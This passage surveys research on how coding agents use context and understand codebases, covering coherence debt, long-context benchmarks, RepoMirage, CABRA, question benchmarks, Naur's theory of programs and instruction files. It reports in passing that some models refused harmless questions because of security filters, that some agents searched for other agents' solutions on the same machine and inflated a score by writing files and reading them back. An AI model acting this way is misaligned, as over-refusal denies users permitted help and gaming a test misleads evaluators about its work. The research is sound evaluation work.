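Under coherence debt, a fact is either available or missing, which leaves out cases where two available sources contradict each other. Mohammadi's team built a project whose existing code broke some rules in its written engineering standard. For example, the standard might require whole cents for sums of money while the code used decimal fractions, which can introduce rounding errors. In all 39 trials, across two harnesses, agents followed the standard on every decision where the two conflicted.

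The standard recommended good practice, so the agents might have written good code without it. The researchers therefore had the standard demand the worse practice while the code showed the better one. Agents still followed the standard.

They then measured the effect of a wrong standard. Agents chose the better form in 100% of decisions when the standard was correct, 33% when they had only the code, and 0% when the standard required the worse form. An out-of-date document was therefore worse than none. If an old design note described the pump's limit as a value in mL/h, an agent would probably believe the note even if it had also read the motor driver.

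What a model learned in training can also override what it has just read. In a further experiment, the researchers renamed only some of Pydantic's symbols and supplied the new names. Models used only the new name for 30% of the symbols when five were renamed, and for 18% when ten or nineteen were. They often wrote the old and new names in the same file. Models thus use a fact in the context less reliably when it contradicts their training than when it concerns a library they have never seen.

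### Losing facts in a long context

Researchers have often found that models use long contexts badly. *CORVUS* (2026) summarises earlier work in which models overlooked information in the middle of long prompts and became less accurate as prompts grew, even when the prompts contained everything they needed. *LoCoBench* (2025) reports that in RULER, a 2024 test, only half of the models that advertised windows of 32,000 tokens or more performed satisfactorily at that length. It also cites a fall in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 29% to 3% on long software-engineering tasks. *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026) places such a fall between 32,000 and 256,000 tokens of context.

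The working-set experiments found no decline in performance as the needed information moved farther back in the context. Mohammadi's team put a number in the prompt, followed it with up to 200,000 characters of irrelevant text (roughly 50,000 tokens), and then gave the instruction that required the number. Models solved every task at every distance when they had the number and almost none when they did not. In another test, agents read sixteen rules once and then did up to 96 unrelated tasks, accumulating about 140,000 tokens. They never broke a rule, though there were only seven trials. Because the scores were perfect, these tests can rule out a large effect of distance but not a small one.

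Current models also seem to retain simple facts over much longer sessions. In *CTXAgent*, Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) tested seven models in coding sessions of more than 100 turns. They planted facts along the way, some in files they deleted after the agent had read them, and asked about these facts up to 90 turns later. All seven models scored at or near the maximum on these questions, though the context grew to between 230,000 and 430,000 tokens by the end of a session when nothing shortened it.

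Other measurements from 2026 still show accuracy falling as context grows. *LOCA-bench* (2026) tests agents on the same kinds of task in increasingly large environments. Most models scored above 70% at 8,000 tokens, but their scores then dropped quickly. In the longer settings, the strongest models were two to three times as accurate as openly available ones. *RepoReasoner* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that one small model became worse at predicting what code would output when its context grew from 10,000 to 30,000 tokens, because most of the added text was irrelevant.

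In *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*, Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026) gave models 64,000-token prompts containing every file needed to fix a SWE-bench Verified issue. Qwen3-Coder-30B fixed 7% of 100 issues, and GPT-5-nano fixed none. When GPT-5-nano worked as an agent and found the files itself, it fixed 31% and usually accumulated fewer than 30,000 tokens.

Those two conditions differed in more than length. An agent can run its patch and correct it, while the models with the long prompt had one attempt and no tools. Many of their patches had wrong line numbers or named files that did not exist, errors that an agent would often find on its next step. Both models are also small, so the result is weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

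Longer tasks also tend to be harder, which makes the effect of length difficult to isolate. *ProgramDistill* (2026) compares runs with similar context lengths on tasks that required between one and eight dependent repairs. As the number of repairs rose from one to eight, the mean score fell by 58.4 points among runs that averaged 40,000 to 80,000 tokens per step, and by 31.5 points among runs that averaged 120,000 to 200,000. Having to make several repairs agree with each other lowered scores even when context lengths were similar.

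*Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026) found something similar with questions about Python code. At 32,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 80.5% correctly with a list of answers to choose from and 42.5% without one. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 44% and 54% without the list at every length from 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. Both models struggled without the list well before the context became long.

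Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the model has to do with the text. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines effective context length as the largest context at which a model still meets a chosen standard of reliability on a particular kind of work. A model can have a long effective context for recalling one number and a much shorter one for a change that depends on relationships among several files. Mohammadi's distance tests and the planted facts in *CTXAgent* mostly measure recall. The filler in the distance tests was also unrelated to the task, whereas a real codebase contains many limits and rates that look relevant.

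A small experiment by Mohammadi's team had similar results. Agents did no worse when the team added irrelevant documents to a project. When the team put irrelevant code inside the files that agents had to edit, Claude went from succeeding in two of three runs to one of six, and Codex from two of three to two of six. With so few runs, the experiment can suggest only the direction of the effect, not its size.

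A model cannot use a fact that compaction has dropped from the context, however good its recall. Busch and colleagues cite an earlier study in which side constraints, such as an instruction not to touch a certain file, survived compaction only about 17% of the time. In their own tests, the models decided when to compact and were told to preserve whatever the user had stated. Models that compacted regularly kept most of their sessions under 100,000 tokens, mostly without a significant drop in their scores.

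Choosing what to keep in context matters most when the window is small for the task. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues at Nvidia, 2026) limited GPT-6.1 Sol to 32,000 tokens and asked it 90 questions that required searching a large set of government documents. The model answered 21% correctly when the harness compacted the conversation automatically, and 56% when the model chose what to summarise and could retrieve the originals. On machine-learning engineering tasks, which are closer to repository work, the gain was much smaller and appeared only at the tightest limits. Claude Opus 5.5 hardly used the ability to manage its own context. With a 64,000-token limit, it usually gave its final answer when warned that its context was nearly full.

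Larger context windows help moderately. *EdgeBench* (2026) compares Claude Opus 4.8 with windows of 1 million and 200,000 tokens on 42 long tasks. The larger window led by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 points after twelve. Both versions could save notes in files, which probably made up for some of what the smaller window lost. Trimming the history without such notes can do harm. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026), success fell faster with the number of steps when agents saw only a trimmed history, although the tasks were artificial and most of the models were old.

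### Measuring debt in real projects

In the experiments with invented libraries and secret numbers, Mohammadi's team knew which facts each edit required because they had written the tasks. For real projects, they had to estimate, so they listed the files that the edited file imports and the files that import it, then calculated what share of these the agent had read shortly before the edit.

This score does not predict success. Among 122 usable runs on SWE-bench Verified, a successful run scored higher than a failed one about 49% of the time, which is no better than chance. An earlier version of the score appeared to separate successes from failures very well, at more than 92%, but part of that version depended on the outcome it was meant to predict.

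A record of what the agent read omits facts the model remembers from training. In the pump run, the record shows two of the five required facts and so gives a debt of three, which is too high because the model already knew the conversion factor. The error is probably larger on SWE-bench, because the models have very likely seen its well-known projects in training.

Imports are also a poor guide to the facts an edit needs. On tasks where the researchers knew the true dependencies, import links captured only 40% of them. The pump's limit, for example, is a bare number in a configuration file, with no import link to the motor driver that shows its unit.

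Agents also distorted the score by creating missing files and reading them back, which at first counted as obtaining facts. The score was therefore perfect in a condition where none of the required facts existed, until the researchers excluded files that the agents had written.

Mohammadi and colleagues therefore do not claim that the score, or coherence debt itself, predicts which SWE-bench issues an agent will resolve. Calculating the debt for a real change would require a complete list of the facts the change depends on, including those missing from both the code and its documentation.

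## Working out how the parts fit together

An agent can have every fact an edit depends on and still not see what those facts imply together. In the infusion pump example, no single line shows that a cap in the screen module compares numbers in different units. Even if the agent had read all four parts of the code, it would still have had to work that out from three separate files.

Most repository benchmarks don't separately test whether a model can work out how the parts of a codebase fit together. An agent that fails to resolve an issue may have missed a file, lacked a fact or misunderstood how the files relate, and the score is the same in each case.

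### Solving issues with two files open

Agents need to read little of a codebase to do well on SWE-bench Verified. *REPOMIRAGE* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 opened an average of 2.15 files on the tasks it solved. It opened only one file on 53.8% of these tasks and no more than three on 88.0%. DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 3.97 files.

More than 80% of the benchmark's tasks require edits to just one file, and the issue often makes clear which one. A high score therefore doesn't show whether an agent could connect information from many files if it had to. To find out, the researchers altered the codebases but kept the issues and the hidden tests. They made three kinds of change around the code that needed fixing:

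1. They lengthened the route to outside libraries. An import is a line that loads code from another file or a library. The researchers replaced direct imports with chains of four intermediate files. One line in an altered Django file reads `from proxy_4n108 import dep_ko4r22 as _lll_reit`, and an agent must follow the chain to learn what `_lll_reit` is.
2. They disguised the file to be fixed. They renamed it and put a folder with the old name in its place, containing a short wrapper that loads the renamed file. Next to the real file they placed near-copies with small errors, such as a reversed condition. The program never runs these decoys.
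3. They moved fixed values, such as numbers, out of the code and into separate data files, much as the pump's limit is in a configuration file.

These alterations don't change what the program does. The researchers checked that the existing tests still passed, and that the original fix still passed the hidden tests after the same alterations.

Eight models attempted the altered tasks in the mini-SWE-agent harness. The average share of tasks solved fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, even though agents opened 13.2 files per task instead of 4.8. Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped the least, from 75.2% to 63.2%, and GPT-4.1 dropped the most, from 38.4% to 18.2%. Each kind of change lowered scores on its own, and all three together lowered them further.

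Some of the drop may come from models no longer being able to use what they memorized. A model that remembers where Django keeps its form-handling code can't use that knowledge if the file is now called `flux_cinder_hh.py`. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* found that disguising repositories lowered pass rates by 6 to 14 points, not far short of the 17 points here. The two studies used different models and disguises, so we can't subtract one figure from the other, but 17 points is probably an overestimate of the effect of weak reasoning.

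### Asking for the links directly

The researchers then turned the hidden links into tasks of their own. They gave each of the 500 altered codebases one of four jobs:

| Job | Average of eight models | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Resolve an issue whose fix spans several files | 17.9% | GPT-5, 25.7% |
| Restore deleted files in the import chains | 17.2% | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 36.8% |
| Work out which candidate file the program should load | 28.3% | DeepSeek-V3.2, 59.9% |
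| Match values in the data files to their deleted names | 33.9% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71.5% |

The models averaged 25.3% across all the tasks. Li and colleagues compare this with the 66.8% that the same models scored on the original issues, but three of the four jobs are new, so the two scores measure different work. On the multi-file issues, which allow a fairer comparison, models solved 34.8% in the original codebases and 17.9% in the altered ones.

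Skill at fixing issues did not reliably carry over to the new jobs. MiniMax-M2.7 solved the most original issues, 78.2%, but completed only 14.8% of the new jobs. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed the most new jobs overall, 41.4%.

For the three new jobs, the prompt listed the files the agent was allowed to change, so trouble finding where to edit does not explain the agents' failures. To restore a deleted link in an import chain, for example, an agent still had to look at the files on either side of the gap, follow the chain to the code that uses it, and work out which library the chain was supposed to provide.

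### Reading more without getting to the edit

To see where agents running GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 went wrong, the researchers sorted every command into exploring, editing or testing, and counted which kind followed which. Both agents spent a larger share of the run exploring before their first edit in the altered codebases than in the originals. After one exploring step, they were also more likely to explore again and less likely to edit. The researchers call this exploration drift.

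The researchers think the agents collected information from many files but failed to organise it. The counts alone can't establish that, because even an agent that understood everything would have to read more in a codebase with longer chains and decoys. A further experiment, which added a page of hints to the prompt, gives better evidence. The hints explained, for instance, that files whose names begin with `proxy_` form a four-layer import chain and that some files are decoys, but they did not say which file to edit or which candidate was real.

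With the hints, GPT-5 completed 81.9% of the import-chain tasks, up from 11.1%. Its score rose from 35.9% to 60.6% on picking the right file and from 36.8% to 61.8% on matching values to names. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved by about 25 points on picking the right file and 28 points on matching values to names.

GPT-5 could evidently follow a chain once it knew that chains existed and what they were for. Without the hints, it usually failed to work this out from the files. But the scheme was very strange. No ordinary project contains decoys, and a programmer joining a project with such odd conventions would expect a colleague to explain them. The experiment shows that agents are bad at inferring an unfamiliar design from examples. They may be better with the kinds of design they have seen thousands of times in training.

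The researchers also tried a remedy that needs no outside hints, called RepoAnchor, which splits the work between two agents. The first explores the code, runs small checks and writes notes on what each relevant file does, what uses it, and what remains unclear. It is told not to do the task itself. The second agent gets the task, the notes, and a warning that the notes may contain mistakes. All four models the researchers tested this way improved on all four jobs, and on multi-file issues the notes helped more than the hints had.

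This is consistent with Sam-Bodden's finding that a summary can't replace the code, because the second agent can still open every file. The notes add the links between files, which no single file contains. However, the first agent is instructed not to trust file names or other surface patterns, which is useful in a codebase full of decoys but may be less so elsewhere. The two agents may also have used more computation than a single agent, which could explain part of the gain.

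### Programs made for the test

When a model works on a famous codebase, it is hard to tell whether it is reasoning about the code or remembering it. Real issues also differ from each other in many ways at once. *Code Understanding Is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel, 2026) avoids both problems by using CABRA, a framework from Microsoft Research, to generate programs that no model could have seen.

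CABRA starts each program as a call graph, a diagram of which functions call which others, and fills in each function with random operations on numbers, text or lists. It then sets one of five tasks, such as deleting functions that nothing uses, or adding a parameter that every function along a path has to pass on. The rules that generate the task also generate the right answer, so the grading is exact. Every function in the edited program must return the correct output for 50 random inputs.

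The researchers made the jobs larger in four ways, with sizes from 5 to 200:

- more functions to change
- more irrelevant functions to search through
- a longer calculation to determine which branch of the code runs
- more instructions to follow while editing

This produced 6,840 tasks. Eight models attempted them without tools, with the whole program in the prompt, and wrote out the full changed version. They became less accurate as the tasks grew. Six models also worked as agents in GitHub's Copilot harness, and most of them stayed close to perfect at every size.

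The agents wrote scripts to do the hard parts. An agent could run a 200-step calculation to find out which branch was right, or write a program that parsed the code and edited 200 functions. GPT-5.4 Mini with tools did better on the larger tasks than the much stronger GPT-5.5 without them, except when the difficulty was the number of instructions. Adding instructions was also the only way of making a task larger that hurt the agents. With 200 instructions, all but Claude Opus 4.7 became less accurate, probably because a script can't easily turn English sentences into edits.

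These results limit what we can learn from testing models without tools. A model may be unable to trace 200 function calls without running code, but that doesn't matter much if it can write ten lines of code to trace them.

Some of the agents looked for other agents' solutions on the same machine. The researchers repeated part of the experiment in sealed environments and found the same pattern of results.

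### Does understanding predict success on real issues?

Balepur's team next sorted the agents' tool calls by purpose to see where their effort went. They counted both reading code and analysing it, for example by working out its call graph, as code understanding. As the synthetic tasks grew, agents put more effort into these calls in three of the four cases, while their editing effort grew only with the number of instructions.

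To check whether this held for real code, the researchers used published records of six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, working on SWE-bench Verified. They calculated how strongly various measures of a run correlated with success. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

The number of understanding calls had the strongest correlation with success, at −0.200. The correlation for the number of lines edited, which researchers often use to measure a task's difficulty, was −0.159. The negative correlations mean that runs with more reading or editing succeeded less often.

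Both correlations are very weak. Squaring them shows that understanding calls account for 4% of the variation and lines edited for 2.5%. Balepur and colleagues also say that all the correlations are low. Understanding calls have only a small lead over lines edited. In a second analysis that allowed for differences between the models, understanding calls again did better than lines edited, but the total number of tokens did better than either. That suggests agents use more of everything on tasks they fail.

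The correlation doesn't mean that reading does harm, either, because hard tasks make an agent both read more and fail more. The number of calls measures how much effort the agent put into understanding the code, so opening the same file ten times counts as ten calls even if the agent never grasps it.

### Merging two classes

The researchers therefore designed a job that demands a lot of understanding and fairly little editing, and which is hard to hand over to a script. An agent gets two classes (a class is a bundle of related code and data) that do almost the same calculation. It must move everything they share into a common parent class and leave only the real differences behind. Here is a small invented example:

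```python
class A:
    def run(self, a, b, c):
        x = 3 * a + b
        y = x - 2 * c
        return y

class B:
    def run(self, a, b, c):
        p = b + a + a + a
        q = p - 3 * c
        return q
```

The variables `x` and `p` have different names and formulas but always hold the same value, so the line that computes them belongs in the parent class. The next lines look alike but differ in one number, so each class must keep its own version. The researchers disguised shared lines in five ways, including renaming variables, reordering terms and splitting one line into several. Each class had 5 to 200 lines.

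This time the agents failed too. Their accuracy fell as the classes grew, and they made far more calls to understand the code but not many more edits. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, handling 50-line classes almost perfectly, but it also had trouble at 200 lines.

Most of the failures were mild. In more than 90% of cases, the edited program still behaved correctly, but the agents left too many lines in the separate classes because they had not recognised that the lines were equivalent. When the researchers told them that exactly one line differed, their accuracy rose sharply. So the agents could usually make the edit but had trouble working out what it should be.

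Of the five disguises, removing the renaming helped every model most. The researchers suspect that agents judge what code does partly by its variable names. That is sensible in most real code, because programmers choose names to carry meaning. But it will mislead an agent when two parts of a program use different names for the same quantity, or one name for two quantities. In the pump, for example, both the screen module and the motor driver have a "rate".

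The programs are artificial, and no maintainer would write classes with meaningless variables. But they rule out the two easiest explanations for failure, because no model can have memorised the code and the agent can see all of it.

### When having the facts is not enough

That last point seems to conflict with the experiments by Mohammadi and colleagues. When they gave agents every required fact, leaving no coherence debt, the agents passed nearly every test. In the class-merging task, the agent also has all the code it needs, but it fails.

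Mohammadi's team supplied facts that an agent could look up, such as the new name of a setting, and using each one took a single step. By contrast, nobody has written down that `x` in one class equals `p` in the other, so the agent has to derive it and then do the same for every other line. Two classes of 200 lines each have 40,000 pairs of lines that might match.

If we count each such relation as a required fact, the agent does have a large coherence debt. But reading more files would not reduce it, because no file contains the missing relations.

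Both results can be true, because having the relevant facts is enough when the edit follows directly from them, but an agent that must first combine many facts can fail even when it has them all. This would also help explain why the model in Sam-Bodden's experiment failed about two-thirds of multi-file tasks even with the right code in its prompt, although its inability to run anything may also have contributed.

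In the pump example, a single inference connects the facts, and a good model that has read all the files will probably make it. A change to a real device might depend on dozens of such inferences.

### Questions about a whole system

Researchers can also test an agent's understanding of a codebase by asking it questions, without having it edit any code. Several benchmarks let us compare how well agents answer questions about one piece of code with how well they answer questions about how a system works.

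For *SWE-QA-Pro*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) prepared 260 questions about 26 lesser-known Python projects and removed those that models could answer without seeing the code. A language model rated each answer on five qualities, for a maximum of 50 points. Five leading models of 2025 averaged 41.7 on questions about where the code defines or uses a name, 37.0 on questions about system design, and 36.2 on questions about data and control flow. People in Pennington's experiments also found data and control flow harder than single operations.

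A difference of about five points matters more than it seems to, because the scale exaggerates how much the models know. The same models scored between 25 and 29 without looking at the code, since the ratings cover clarity and relevance as well as correctness.

*RepoEviAgent* (Hu, 2026) found a wider gap using 334 questions that AI agents wrote and people reviewed. An answer passed only if it met every essential requirement. On average, five models passed 63.0% of questions about using a library and 49.0% of questions about architecture. All five did worse on architecture, and GPT-5.5 fell from 70.0% to 46.2%. Questions about concurrency, where several parts of a program run at once, had the lowest pass rate, 15.0%, but there were only eight of them. However, models did better at diagnosing faults (57.3%) than at architecture, even though a diagnosis can also involve many files.

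The hardest of these benchmarks, *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), requires agents to run the software. Engineers wrote its 124 questions about 11 large projects, and a correct answer must contain every fact on the question's checklist.

One question is why replies in SimpleLogin, an email service, sometimes reach the wrong user. This happens because two contacts can share a reply address and the program picks whichever it finds first. GPT-5.4 set up a database, created two such contacts, sent four test replies and showed that one was misdirected. It failed because it never tried an address that matched no contact. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the cause in the code but tested only one reply, and Gemini 3.1 Pro never ran the program.

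GPT-5.4 worked out how the parts fit together here, so a model can fail a question even when it has understood the code. Raghavendra and colleagues found that GPT models failed mostly because their answers were incomplete, while Claude models failed mostly because they explained the code when the question required evidence from running it.

Habits like these may be easy to change. Hu trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on successful runs from synthetic questions, and its score on 60 of the SWE Atlas questions rose from 18.3% to 53.3%. Its answers also became twice as long, so the model may have learned to investigate better or just to report more of what it found.

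Investigating thoroughly does seem to help. Siegel (2026), in *SWE Atlas is Complete*, reports that stronger models explore and run code much more than weaker ones on the same tasks. This is compatible with CABRA's finding that more reading went with failure on SWE-bench, because all models read more on hard tasks.

Newer models have improved quickly. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* leaderboard gives these scores for the codebase questions, with a margin of error of about five points:

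| Model | Harness | Questions passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 40.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 57.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 59.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 63.2% |

The scores for GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 may be too low. Security filters made their predecessors refuse some harmless questions, and Scale Labs flags both models for the same problem. On the other hand, the questions are public, so newer models may have trained on them, which could inflate their scores.

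Neither RepoMirage nor CABRA tested any of the four newest models in the table. The strongest models tested were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in RepoMirage, and Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in CABRA. Models that are better at answering questions about systems will probably also do better on those papers' tasks. It is unknown how well they would do with longer classes.

### Agents and programmers as readers

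*GazePrinter* (2026) describes two code-reading strategies that Littman and colleagues observed in programmers. Systematic reading teaches a programmer how the code is structured and how its components affect each other, while reading as needed gives enough understanding for the moment.

Agents mostly read code as needed, like the programmers in Koenemann and Robertson's study. GPT-5 is an extreme case, reading two files per solved issue. Both GPT-5 and the programmers relied heavily on names to decide where to look, and both could miss links between distant parts of the code.

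Agents stop resembling people when reading as needed stops working. A person who can't find the answer locally can start tracing how data and control pass through the program. When the links were hidden, the agents in RepoMirage read almost three times as many files, but mostly without reaching an understanding they could act on. They did better with a separate agent whose only job was to write down how the files related, which is close to forcing a systematic reading.

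People rarely step through a program's execution because doing so by hand is slow. An agent can write a script that lists every caller of a function in seconds, and CABRA shows how much that achieves. An agent with tools may well be more thorough than a careful reader at finding relations that a program can compute. Tools help much less in judging whether two differently written passages mean the same thing.

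Neither RepoMirage nor CABRA tested people, so their results don't show that people are better at this. Programmers would surely also struggle with decoys and meaningless names, as most of Soloway's students did with a program that broke a convention.

Programmers build up experience on the same project. Pennington's participants understood a program better after they changed it. An agent may also understand the code better by the end of a run, but the next run starts again from the request unless the agent or its user has saved notes. A programmer who has fixed a fault in the pump's motor driver will remember which unit the driver uses when the next request comes in.

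## Knowledge that is not written in the code

A programmer who has maintained the infusion pump's software for years may know why the hospital set the ceiling at 100 mL/h, whether a doctor may exceed it in an emergency, and why the team gave up on an earlier version of the cap. The repository may contain none of this. Peter Naur, a computer scientist at Copenhagen University, called this kind of knowledge the programmers' theory of the program in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). He thought that programming mainly produces this theory, and that code and documents are secondary.

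### Why documents fall short

Naur took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. People who have a theory in this sense can do something well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers who have the theory of a program can relate each part to the real activity it supports, explain why that part is the way it is, and work out how to meet a new demand.

The argument that no document can fully pass this on runs roughly as follows:

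1. People will keep needing to change any program in use, because the activity it supports changes.
2. To change it well, a programmer has to see how the new demand resembles what the program already does.
3. Nobody can reduce such resemblances to rules or criteria.
4. Documents can pass on only what their authors can spell out.
5. Documents therefore cannot fully pass on what a programmer needs in order to change the program well.

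Naur supports the claim about resemblances with everyday examples. We recognise faces, tunes and the taste of a wine without being able to list criteria for them. Similarly, to have Newton's theory, a person must know that force equals mass times acceleration and also see that this law applies to both pendulums and planets.

If the children's ward wants a lower limit on its pumps, a programmer could add a special case to the screen module or a new limit to the configuration file, and either change might pass every test. Someone who knows that the configuration file holds everything that differs between wards will see that the limit belongs there. Naur thought programs decay because people who lack the theory of the program make many changes that work but do not fit its design.

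In one of Naur's two cases, a second team set out to extend an existing compiler to handle a slightly larger language on another machine. They had the annotated code, full documentation, written design discussions and personal advice from the original team. In several major instances, they still proposed additions that bypassed the compiler's existing facilities, which the documentation discussed at length. The original programmers spotted this instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Others later took over the new compiler without the original team's guidance. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but a mass of additions had made it ineffective.

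Naur says a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. It may still run and produce useful results, and its death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. A program survives if newcomers work closely with people who already have the theory, much as music students learn by playing under a teacher's guidance. Naur considers it strictly impossible to rebuild a theory from documentation alone, and recommends that a new team discard the old code and solve the problem afresh.

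### How much a newcomer can recover

The argument is weakest where it assumes that documents can pass on only what their authors can spell out. Nobody can state rules for recognising a composer's style, but listeners learn to do it from recordings. A repository offers similar examples. Its history shows how the team met earlier demands, and its tests show what the team wanted to protect. A newcomer can also learn about the program by running and changing it. In Pennington's experiment, programmers understood the purpose of the code better after changing it.

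Naur concedes that people can build a new theory around an old program, but only with a lot of effort, and the new theory may differ from the original and may not fully match the code. This is much more plausible than the claim that rebuilding a theory is strictly impossible. A new theory that correctly predicts what a change will do is good enough for most purposes, even if the first team would have disagreed with it. Naur also grants that programs whose original team has left no knowledge behind are probably rare.

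Naur's evidence is also thin. He relies on two cases, from personal experience or first-hand accounts, and mentions neither tests nor a record of past changes in either. The compiler case shows that advice from the original team helped, but not that the second team could never have managed without it.

Barn and Clark object that a program may have several theories and that people must be able to state them independently of the program. Otherwise, nobody can check a theory against the requirements until the program exists, which is too late. The objection applies to the pump, because the hospital's doctors and pharmacists know the reason for the ceiling at least as well as the programmers do and can write it down.

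Outsiders can reconstruct some kinds of unwritten knowledge more easily than others. Anyone who reads the motor driver can infer the unit of 1,667. The reason for the ceiling may survive in an old discussion of the change that introduced it. If the team settled the question of emergencies in a conversation, an outsider can't recover the answer by reading.

*MemGovern* (2026) gives an example of what old discussions can add. Researchers turned records of how people had resolved past issues into notes for an agent. The agent fixed a problem correctly with the notes, but without them it used a defensive bypass that violated the API contract, the agreed behaviour that other code relies on. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, so it does not show how often such notes help.

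### Starting every task as a newcomer

A coding agent without saved notes starts each run afresh, so it is like the second compiler team without the advice. If Naur is right, such an agent will often produce patches that work but don't fit the codebase. Poor fit is one reason maintainers in METR's study rejected patches that had passed the tests.

Naur's argument shows at most that nobody can acquire a theory by reading rules. That does not establish his further claim that a theory is inseparable from human beings, since a language model learns mostly from examples. By Ryle's standard, an agent that can change a system and answer questions about it has at least part of the system's theory, even if only until the run ends.

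If agents make most of the changes and programmers stop studying them closely, the programmers' own theory of the program will go out of date. The program could then be dying in Naur's sense even while it passes its tests and gains new features.

An agent could ask the people who know, but in SWE-CoWork even one of the best agents missed many of the requirements that its simulated colleagues knew. Developers therefore try to give agents this knowledge in advance.

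### Instruction files

More than 60,000 open-source repositories include an instruction file for agents, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness puts in the agent's context at the start of each task. The file typically gives an overview of the repository, the commands for building and testing it, and the team's conventions.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested whether these files help. It used the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, whose projects have no such files, and a new benchmark, CTXBENCH, with 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had added one. Four model and harness pairings attempted the tasks without a file and with one that the agent generated using its maker's recommended command. On CTXBENCH, the pairings also attempted the tasks with the developers' own files.

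| Source of the file | Tasks | Average change in success | Average change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | SWE-bench Lite | −0.5% | +20% |
| Agent | CTXBENCH | −2% | +23% |
| Developers | CTXBENCH | +2.4% | at most +19% |

The changes in success are small enough to be chance, though the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones.

Agents did follow the files. They used `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains the extra cost. But overviews of the repository did not help them reach the relevant files sooner. Kozyrev, Kozyrev and Podkopaev (2026) note in *Skill Issue* that the generated files raised success by 2.7% when the study's researchers removed a project's other documentation. The files thus seem mostly to repeat what agents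 can read elsewhere.

The study probably understates the value of unwritten knowledge. For CTXBENCH, an AI agent rewrote each task as a detailed, precise specification, which may have included facts that a developer would otherwise have had to explain. Tests also rarely detect code that breaks the team's conventions. Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers to include only instructions that agents need and cannot find in the README, the project's introductory document.

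### Documents fitted to one repository

Kozyrev and colleagues tried to produce better documents by testing them. They made tasks by undoing merged changes in three open-source Kotlin projects. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved 53% of these tasks without help.

An optimizer then wrote a document of advice, called a skill, for each project. It checked how the agent did on some of the tasks, revised the document and tried again. The researchers tested two optimizers, GEPA and SkillOpt, on 69 tasks that neither had seen. They compared each attempt with a document to an attempt without one, and a score of 50 meant a draw. GEPA's documents averaged 54.9 and SkillOpt's 50.1.

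With GEPA's documents, the agent solved 51 of the 69 tasks, up from 43, but its results vary so much from run to run that the researchers could not rule out chance. The optimization cost about $2,000. Each project supplied only 20 to 26 of the test tasks. For a difference to be significant on a set that small, the attempt using GEPA's document would have to succeed on about four of every five tasks where the two attempts had different outcomes. Collecting enough tasks for a clear answer would take more history than a single project has.

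A maintainer of one of the projects, Koog, reviewed its two documents and found knowledge in both that comes only from working on the project. One included the fact that adding a module means changing three files, a requirement nobody had written down. The maintainer would have accepted GEPA's document as a draft but thought much of SkillOpt's was general advice that any agent should know. GEPA's document left out the simplest way to define a tool in Koog, which the maintainer found very strange.

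The agent then worked on two open issues in Koog. It took 15 and 20 minutes without a document, and between 5.5 and 8.5 minutes with one, which also cost less. The maintainer, who did not know which patch came from which setup, found them similar in quality. These were single runs on two issues, so they are weak evidence that a document saves time.

An early version of the experiment drew its tasks from many points in each project's history. The resulting documents described module layouts that no longer existed, and the agent failed because it followed them. Mohammadi and colleagues likewise found that agents follow a written standard even when working code contradicts it.

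Meta (2026) tried something similar on a private data-processing system with more than 4,100 files in four repositories. Adding one data field means changing six subsystems consistently. Agents did not know, for example, that two configuration modes use different names for the same field, or that swapping the names produces wrong output without raising an error. They also did not know never to delete certain values marked "deprecated", which the system still needs to read old data.

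More than 50 specialised agents read the code and wrote 59 files of 25 to 35 lines each, recording over 50 patterns like these that nobody had written down. This is also evidence against the strictest reading of Naur, because the agents found much of this knowledge in the code and its comments, though Meta describes it as having existed only in engineers' heads.

In a preliminary test on six tasks, agents with the files used about 40% fewer tool calls and tokens. Meta does not report success rates with and without the files. Its own reviewing agents assigned the quality scores it reports, which rose from 3.65 to 4.20 out of 5.

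Meta argues that the academic finding against generated files comes from projects such as Django, which models already know from training. That criticism is fair for the SWE-bench results but not for CTXBENCH, where the projects are obscure and generated files did no better. Meta's files may still be more useful, because they are shorter, load only when relevant and focus on traps. Comparing success rates on Meta's own code would settle whether they are.

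### Memory between tasks

An agent can also learn from its own work. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) distinguishes working memory, which tracks the current task, from experiential memory, which holds reusable lessons from earlier tasks, such as past repairs, failures and debugging records. A memory system is usually a program that turns the record of each run into notes, stores them, and retrieves the ones that seem relevant to the next task.

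*MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured what such memory systems add. Claude Code, running the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, first worked through a project's earlier tasks in chronological order while a memory system took notes. It then attempted a later task from SWE-bench Verified with those notes. The researchers removed earlier tasks that gave away the solution and blocked search engines and code-hosting sites.

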